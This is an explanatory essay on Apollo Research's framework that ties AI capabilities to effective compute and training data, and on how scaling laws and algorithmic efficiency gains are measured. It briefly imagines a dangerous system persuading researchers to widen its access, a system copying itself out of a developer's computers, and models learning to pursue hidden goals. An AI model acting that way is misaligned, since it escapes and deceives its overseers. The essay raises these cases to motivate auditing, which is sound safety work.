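# Effective compute and training data content as determinants of AI capabilities

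## Apollo Research's claim and the terms it rests on

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, such as write a working program or explain a chemical synthesis. Developers choose a learning method, gather data, and run the method on large numbers of processors for weeks or months. They do not program specific capabilities by hand, so they test the finished system to find out what it can do. Anyone who wants to predict a dangerous capability before it exists has to examine something else.

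Apollo Research, a London organisation that audits advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for goals that conflict with what their developers intended, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* in 2023. In it, Lee Sharkey, Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues name two main inputs to a system's capabilities. One is effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency with which the training method uses it. The other is training data content, which is what the data contain and teach, as distinct from their quantity. They conclude that a change in either input should prompt a new audit, in proportion to the capability the change is likely to add. They use "audit" broadly to include risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities as well as checks against an agreed standard, because few agreed standards existed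 in 2023.

### Training, loss and FLOP

Most of the evidence on these inputs comes from language models, which are programs that continue text. A language model is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have billions of them. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Post-training comes next and can include practice in following instructions, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward signal makes successful approaches more likely.

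Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and the usual figure is the average over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that assigned equal probability to all of them would have a loss of about 10.8.

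Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, in units of FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The standard estimate is short enough to derive here. When a model with N parameters reads one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D training tokens the training compute C is therefore

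C = 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues left out some smaller groups of operations, chiefly one that grows with the length of the passage the model is reading, but this makes little difference to the total. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals of 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. A developer who has chosen N and D can therefore estimate the training compute before the run begins.

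### Why loss falls as models and datasets grow

A model with more parameters can represent finer regularities in text, and more training tokens give it more examples to learn them from. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters. As long as data are plentiful, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Returns diminish if only the parameters or only the tokens increase.

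A scaling law is a fitted formula for this relationship. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, fitted the best-known one to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain what word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from the fit, so they describe one family of models trained on one body of text.

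The formula has no term for what the text is about. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on web pages and on computer code, and again found that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion. Yet a model trained on web pages will plainly be good at different things from a model trained on code. Of Apollo Research's two inputs, training data content accounts for this difference.

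Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute must train a larger model on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice in part to a flaw in the experiments, which shrank the parameter adjustments on the same schedule whatever the length of the run and so made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been. To test their own advice, which was to increase model size and tokens in equal proportion, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens.

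Their published constants, as it turned out, were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published numbers had made matters worse. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

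L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla in fact had. The original constants implied about 70. Applied to the two models, the corrected formula gives the values in the table. The last row holds their scores on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, as Hoffmann and colleagues measured them.

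| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss L | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little data. With only 300 billion tokens, its predicted loss would not have fallen below 1.949 with any number of parameters.

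The example also shows that loss and capability are only loosely related. A 1.3% difference in predicted loss accompanied a 7.6-point gain on MMLU, and the gain was uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. A scaling law predicts the average error over a large body of text, but it doesn't predict which skills will improve as that average falls.

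The formula has limits even as a forecast of loss. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked it against two sets of runs, one of 404 and one of 134. Inside the range of the fit, it missed the measured loss by about 0.8% on average. For a handful of runs beyond that range in both size and data, the average error rose to 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other. Both errors are larger than the 1.3% gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. They argue that the formula misses because it treats N and D as independent, when in the measured runs raising both together lowered the loss by more than the two separate effects would suggest. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power cut the 5.2% error to 0.7%, but the 2.5% error only to 2.3%.

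The formula errs most when N and D are far out of balance, and commercial developers have been moving towards one such imbalance. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that developers often train small models on many more tokens than the best ratio suggests, because small models cost less to run. D also stands for fresh text. The value of repeating the same tokens falls quickly, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey that still uses the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws as reference points.

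### From training compute to effective compute

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute, but Chinchilla performed better. Effective compute is meant to capture that difference. It is the training compute a baseline method would need to reach the same performance, which equals the actual training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, where the baseline has an efficiency of one.

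The training compute that Gopher's recipe would need to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss depends on how the recipe is scaled up. If parameters and tokens both grow at Gopher's ratio of about one to one, the corrected formula gives roughly twice the compute Chinchilla used. If only the parameters grow and the tokens stay at 300 billion, a common figure for large models at the time, it gives nearly seven times. Both results compare the same two models using the same constants, and neither is obviously the true efficiency of Chinchilla's recipe. Any figure for effective compute depends on the choice of baseline and how it is scaled up, and so do all of researchers' estimates of long-run progress in algorithms.

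### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues start with the harm an AI system might do and work backwards to its causes. A system affects the world through its behaviour, which depends on its abilities, its inclinations and its affordances (the tools, access and opportunities it has for affecting the world). Its abilities and inclinations depend on its internal structure. Learning produces that structure, drawing on effective compute and training data content. The causes further back are the design of the training run, security, plans for deployment and the institutions around the developer.

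Apollo Research's definition of a "system" includes the trained model, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every user's request), and any retrieval database (a store of documents the model can draw from while it works). Apollo Research then distinguishes three senses in which such a system can be capable of something.

- **Absolute capabilities** are all the behaviours the system could exhibit given any affordances whatever. A trained chatbot whose files sit in cold storage, with no computer running it, still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation.
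- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has web browsing among its absolute capabilities and lacks it among its contextual ones.
- **Reachable capabilities** add whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands. The authors' example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided. With access to the web it could find a calculator and get the sum right, so six-digit addition is reachable.

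Contextual, reachable and absolute capabilities can all be defined using B(a), the set of behaviours open to a system with affordances a. A system's contextual capabilities are B(a) for its current affordances. Its reachable capabilities are the union of B(a) over every set of affordances it could get to from there, and its absolute capabilities are the union over every imaginable set. Connecting the system to the internet changes its current affordances, and with them its contextual and reachable capabilities. Its absolute capabilities don't change, because the union over all imaginable affordances already included an internet connection. By contrast, a model in pretraining on a fixed body of text can only output predictions throughout, while its absolute capabilities may grow enormously.

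Auditors have reason to care about abilities that a system can't currently use, because it may suddenly gain the means to use them. A thief may copy the model, or its developer may publish it. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a dangerous system that can interact with the outside world only through a terminal where researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to give it more access, so its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual capabilities are tiny.

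Taken literally, the definition of absolute capabilities is very wide, since almost any system could do almost anything with a good enough tool. Absolute capabilities are also impossible to test exhaustively, because each test supplies only one particular set of affordances and prompts. Apollo Research accepts that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present but can never conclusively show that it is absent.

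### The argument for auditing on inputs

Training changes a system's internal structure, and some of those changes raise its absolute capabilities. Greater absolute capabilities mean greater possible harm, so Sharkey and colleagues hold that any such change calls for further auditing. Auditors could inspect the structure each time if researchers knew how to read a system's abilities from it, but interpretability, the field that attempts this, was in its infancy when the paper was written. Sharkey and colleagues therefore turn to what produces the structure, and identify effective compute and training data content as the main inputs to absolute capabilities. They recommend that regulators require audits for each new training experiment in proportion to the capability increase expected from more effective compute or different data.

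Apollo Research bases its claim about effective compute on recent history. Larger models, more data and more training compute drove much of the advance in AI, while better algorithms reduced the training compute needed for a given performance. It argues that data matters because a system's abilities emerge from what it trains on. A developer who wants a model that cannot easily explain how to synthesize an illegal drug should therefore remove texts on the subject from the training data. One who wants to limit a system's ability to copy itself out of the developer's computers should consider removing material on cybersecurity.

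The weak term is "expected", because auditing in proportion to an expected gain requires a forecast of that gain, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that good forecasting models do not exist. Training compute correlates with capability in general but cannot be used to predict when a particular ability will appear. They propose moving in small steps, auditing each system before permitting anyone to build a slightly larger one. That helps only if no dangerous ability appears in full within a single step, and the framework gives no figure for how large a step may be.

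### Auditing before there is a model

Developers can test a model's behaviour only once the model exists. By then they have spent the money, the model has its abilities, and somebody could steal its files. The inputs can be checked earlier. Anyone can calculate the training compute from the N and D in the training plan, and if the dataset is complete before training starts, an auditor can search it once for dangerous material. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a companion post to the framework, says the purpose of such training-design audits is to lower the risk of dangerous systems being created.

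Under the framework, developers would register experiments in advance if they involve highly capable systems and large amounts of effective compute. The developer, the auditors and the regulator would each assess the risk, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision on whether training goes ahead. If rules or laws set compute thresholds, auditors could check that neither the plan nor the run exceeds them.

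In what the paper calls online training, however, the system generates data during training by acting in an environment. A single inspection at the start cannot cover this data, so the auditor has to keep checking, which takes more resources.

Outside access to training data was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for independent examination of post-training, including its datasets and reinforcement learning environments. Apollo Research describes outside testing of finished models before release as largely standard practice by then, but expects examination of training runs to be much harder to establish because it exposes some of a developer's most valuable secrets. The aim has also changed since the 2023 recommendation. Apollo Research now wants training data inspected mainly for signs that a model is learning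 to secretly pursue its own goals, which concerns the model's tendencies, and the timing of inspections does not depend on the size of the expected capability gain.

### The authors' reservations

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that effective compute is difficult to measure and therefore impractical as a policy lever. They expect regulators to rely instead on two correlates, the amount of training compute and progress in algorithms. Training compute is easy to count, but they find no consensus metric for algorithmic progress. They also list a technically grounded definition of effective compute among the research needed before anyone can govern it. Yet their summary of recommendations asks for strict controls on training experiments above a certain level of effective compute.

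Apollo Research does not discuss a further problem, which is that its claim may be circular. If effective compute means the training compute a baseline would need to reach the same performance, then anything that improves performance raises effective compute by definition, and the claim that effective compute drives capability may be trivially true. The claim is informative only if an efficiency figure is measured on some models and then applied to others. An auditor who wants to act before a model is trained also needs such a figure, because the model's performance can't be measured yet. The usefulness of the concept therefore depends on the empirical question of whether efficiency gains found in small or earlier models carry over to large new ones.

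They think filtering, the removal of chosen material before training, is unlikely to give strong guarantees, because models generalise. A model that has learned how to make safe compounds may work out how to make a similar dangerous one. They still recommend filtering, arguing that it is harder for a model to work something out than to be taught it. Only experiments can show how much difficulty filtering adds.

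### Main inputs, but not the only ones

In the same framework, Apollo Research describes other ways to change what a system can do. A model with no skill in attacking computer networks may gain some if its system prompt contains the manual for attack software, because language models can learn from text in their prompt without any change to their parameters. Adding similar material to a retrieval database may have the same effect. Apollo Research counts both as changes in absolute capabilities because it defines the system to include the prompt and the database. It also cites work in which a little extra training, at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of pretraining, drastically improved a language model's performance.

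The extra training can be reconciled with the claim about two inputs. It uses a little training compute very efficiently, so it raises effective compute by much more than its share of training compute would suggest, though it would barely affect the total under a rule that counted only raw FLOP. Prompts and retrieval databases are harder to reconcile with the claim, because they involve no training, and calling a manual in a prompt "training data" would stretch the term too far to be useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing what AI regulation should target, likewise observes that the capabilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly derive from scaffolding, the software that links models to one another and to tools, and from the computing power used to run them.

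"Main inputs" therefore has to mean the largest inputs, which is a reasonable reading for a model on its own, before anyone builds a system around it. The framework is consistent with this reading because it has separate audit triggers for other inputs. Sharkey and colleagues ask for a new audit when a developer changes a retrieval database or another part of the system outside the model, and for an audit of every proposal to widen a system's affordances. Without these triggers, an operator could give a model that had passed its last audit a library of attack manuals without triggering a new one, because neither the effective compute nor the training data would have changed.

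## Measuring efficiency gains, from image classifiers to language models

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trained a baseline model with 10²⁵ FLOP and now trains its successor with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a better method. In earlier tests, the better method reached a given performance with a third of the training compute that the baseline method needed, so its algorithmic efficiency is 3. The successor's effective compute is therefore

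2 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 3 = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The baseline method would need 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce an equally good model. Training compute has doubled from one model to the next, but effective compute has risen sixfold.

Researchers also call the factor of 3 a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement's benefit. Davidson and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 for improvements made after training, and others have since applied it to changes in training itself. If gains multiply, a developer who combines a method that has a gain of 1.5 with one that has a gain of 2 also gets a total gain of 3.

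The factor of 3 has to come from measurements on models that already exist.

### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 neural network whose success at labelling photographs set off a wave of interest in such networks. AlexNet scored 79.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They retrained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, until each one reached that score. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

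EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, reached the target with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had thus doubled about every 16 months, or increased 1.7-fold each year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain.

Some small choices considerably affected the estimated 44-fold gain. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking parameter adjustments during training, which often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with little effect on its final accuracy.

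Hernandez and Brown then used this result to estimate effective compute. The training compute of the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency at AlexNet's level of performance had improved 25-fold. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, which they defined as how much someone would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 to reach the capabilities of 2018. But the 25-fold gain was measured on image classifiers at a level of performance first reached in 2012, while the largest experiments of 2018 included systems for playing board games and video games. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They suspected that 25 was too low, partly because machine translation had become 61 times more efficient in three years, and partly because a trend that starts at AlexNet leaves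 out the advance AlexNet itself made.

The measured rate can also depend on the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same doubling time, 17 months, at a second, higher level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), found much more variation in their own data. The training compute needed for 60% accuracy, counting only the network's first guess, halved every 7.7 months. For 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. Only the newest networks had reached 88%, so there had been little time to observe a trend at that level.

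### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Language models have improved so much that it is hard to find a target every model can reach. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a statistical formula to many models at once. They worked mainly at MIT and Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. From about 200 papers and some tests of their own, they collected over 400 language models with results on three standard bodies of text. About 231 were usable because their publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data were known, and the researchers kept at most three from any one paper.

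They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with N parameters and D training tokens, and added a term for the passage of time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q set how fast each source of loss shrinks as methods improve. A model from a later year behaves as though it had more parameters and more data than it does. The effective number of parameters doubles every (α/p) × ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data doubles every (β/q) × ln 2 years. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

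Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. In their preferred version, the training compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

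"Algorithmic progress in language models" also estimates how much of the fall in loss came from scale and how much from better methods. It uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be combined. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5 to 40%.

The trend implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also point out that the effects of better methods and larger budgets are hard to separate because the two arrived together, and that their formula cannot distinguish a better algorithm from better training text. The formula also assigns the same efficiency to every model from the same year, regardless of developer. Epoch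 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by one of the people who wrote the 2024 paper, calls this assumption clearly false. The essay cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting it might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. It also gives a new confidence interval from updated data, 1.5 to 64 times a year, much wider than the original.

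### Why recent estimates are higher

Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, and only by loss on ordinary text. Developers now care more about scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks, but models quickly reach nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, after which it can't be used to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50% on it, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty.

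To get from capability to efficiency, they related a model's capability score S to its training compute C:

S = k ln C + b

Here k measures how much capability improves with more training compute, and b measures the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the old score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta models (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so reaching the same score took e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute each year.

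A small change in k makes a large difference to this result. The yearly gain is a factor of 4 with the value from Llama 2 alone, 0.20, and a factor of 20 with the value from Llama 3.1, 0.12. Including statistical uncertainty, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value. They trusted it less than the other two but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

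The highest recent estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. It measures capability by the score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level so far, and fits a line to the decline. The median of the slopes gives a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold. After considering other evidence as well, the author guessed that the gain over the following year would be 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

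The average efficiency gain reported in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* depends heavily on one capability level. Estimates range from a twofold gain per year at one level to a 30,000-fold gain at another, and the 30,000-fold estimate comes from models released within seven months of each other. Leaving that level out lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. In the discussion below the post, a critic attributed the high figures to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other objections still stand. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, test questions may leak into training data, and models with reasoning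 training use more compute per question, so training compute is no longer a good measure of the resources they use.

The table puts the estimates side by side. The intervals are of different kinds: some are statistical, and others express one person's confidence.

| Source | Models | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | Not given |
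| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly language models, to 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Author's judgement, all training | Capability in general | 10 | 2 to 50 |

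The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. MIRI's post is about what it calls catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Later developers have an advantage because they know the capability is possible and can train on text that the first model wrote. Frontier progress is how far improved methods raise the capabilities of the best models, which have no stronger model to learn from. The frontier rate is the relevant one for auditing a developer's largest new model. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting when smaller developers will be able to afford a capability that already worries auditors.

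Estimates of efficiency gains may not support one another even when their figures agree, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of about a three- or fourfold gain per year, and argues that two concern the efficiency of training while the third concerns the efficiency of running a finished model.

The higher figures are also hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. The Epoch AI newsletter points out that DeepSeek-V3 came nearly six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's recipe about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. One possible explanation is better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 on datasets from 2019 to 2025. They write that a naive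 reading of their results is that data engineering accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. The other possible explanation is that some methods become more efficient as training compute grows.

### When a gain depends on scale

Suppose a new method makes compute 1.5 times as effective as the baseline method does in a small test at 10²¹ FLOP, but 3 times as effective in a large run at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who relies on the small test will estimate the large run's effective compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁵. If the previous model used the baseline method and 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer will calculate a threefold increase when the actual increase is sixfold. Under a rule that required an audit after a fivefold increase, the developer would wrongly conclude that no audit was needed.

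Between the small test and the large run, training compute rose 20,000-fold. Effective compute rose 40,000-fold, from 1.5 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the method stayed the same. The extra factor of two can't be attributed to compute or the algorithm alone, so the simple product no longer divides progress into two separate inputs.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided improvements into two classes. Compute-independent advances help about equally at small and large scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until training compute is large. From published results, they estimated an efficiency gain of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and classed it as compute-dependent. They estimated a gain of about 1.7 times for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside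 a network to keep training stable, and classed it as compute-independent.

They also ran their own tests on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps a modified model needed to match the baseline's final loss, so a value below 1 means the modification made training less efficient.

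| Modification | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (different parts of the network share some calculations to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (a way to encode the distance between tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
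| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster implementation of attention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The results only partly support Sanderson and colleagues' two classes, though they regard the results as confirmation. The compute-dependent changes became less harmful as the model grew, but neither beat the baseline. The supposedly independent ones lost much of their value, and the combined gain fell by nearly half when the number of parameters roughly doubled. Two of the figures also conflict with the paper's own definition. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542, so its gain should be at least 1, not 0.96. The same problem affects multi-query attention. With only two model sizes, so close together, the experiment can show that a gain may change with scale, but it gives little indication of how large the change would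 be in a commercial model.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a member of the same team, draws the stronger conclusion from the historical record that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. If so, a developer could easily underrate an important method in early tests.

### Transformers against the older LSTM

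In a more direct test, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain reported by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute, f(C), rather than a fixed number. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches its performance with C/f(C).

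In one study, researchers changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the way it encodes the position of words or the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains since the LSTM, the dominant design for language models before the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements combined gave only 7.9. A developer who tests several improvements one by one and multiplies the results may therefore overestimate effective compute, even when scale stays the same.

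An LSTM reads text one token after another and carries a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can process all of a passage's tokens in parallel during training. To compare how the two improve with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and the lower loss of 4.4 with 29 times less.

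A difference in the slope of the two scaling laws would produce this pattern. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−γ) for the old method and as C^(−γ′) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − γ/γ′)

If γ and γ′ are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the steeper slope, the gain grows with compute. With illustrative slopes of 0.08 and 0.10, the exponent is 0.2, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6.

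Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not change the slope. A modern Transformer and one without the main refinements since 2017 had nearly identical slopes, so the refinements seem to be worth about the same at every scale in the tested range. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers did change the slope. Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, instead of following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues. This gain is larger for larger models, because the earlier advice gets further from the best split as compute increases.

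Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the typical budget of a notable model in 2023:

- The move from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a factor of 352.
- Dividing compute better between parameters and tokens gives 3.7.
- All the gains that do not depend on scale give 2.6 together.

The product is about 3,360, and the two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of its logarithm. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions together might produce only about a 20-fold efficiency gain. A large developer and a small laboratory can therefore adopt the same methods and get very different benefits.

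This account leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained, which might come from better data or from inventions the study left out. The periods also differ slightly, since Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 and the 22,000 runs from 2014. The extrapolation is a greater weakness. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to the Epoch AI newsletter's discussion of an earlier version of the paper, so the curve has to extend across about five orders of magnitude in which nobody has trained an LSTM for comparison. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in both directions, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have put far less effort into LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The figure of 3.7 also assumes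 that developers had been following the earlier advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they had.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at 6.6 for a budget of 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for 10²⁵, so it hardly changed over a thousandfold increase in compute. But in their formula the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain could not grow much with compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues likewise used a single value of k at all scales, because they had too little data to test whether it changes. Neither result is therefore evidence against the MIT experiments.

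If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the yearly progress in the table comes from greater training compute. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and a method whose gain rises with compute will look better each year even if nobody improves it. The apparent rate of progress then depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no growth against ordinary Transformers because the gain is twofold at every size.

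### Stating a baseline, a task and a scale

An efficiency multiplier still has a clear meaning if researchers report the conditions under which they measured it. For example, to reach a loss of 4.4 on web text, a modern Transformer needs 29 times less training compute than a one-layer LSTM. Other researchers can check that statement, and it remains true whatever happens at larger scales. The same experiments contradict the unqualified claim that Transformers are 29 times more efficient.

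For decisions about audits, the best baseline is usually the developer's own previous method. In the MIT reconstruction, the total gain over LSTMs rises by a factor of about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in compute between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. The gain from adding the newer refinements to a Transformer barely rises with compute, so an error in the assumed scale matters much less. However, the MIT study only covers inventions through 2023, and it suggests that the effects of later changes, including reinforcement learning, may again depend on scale.

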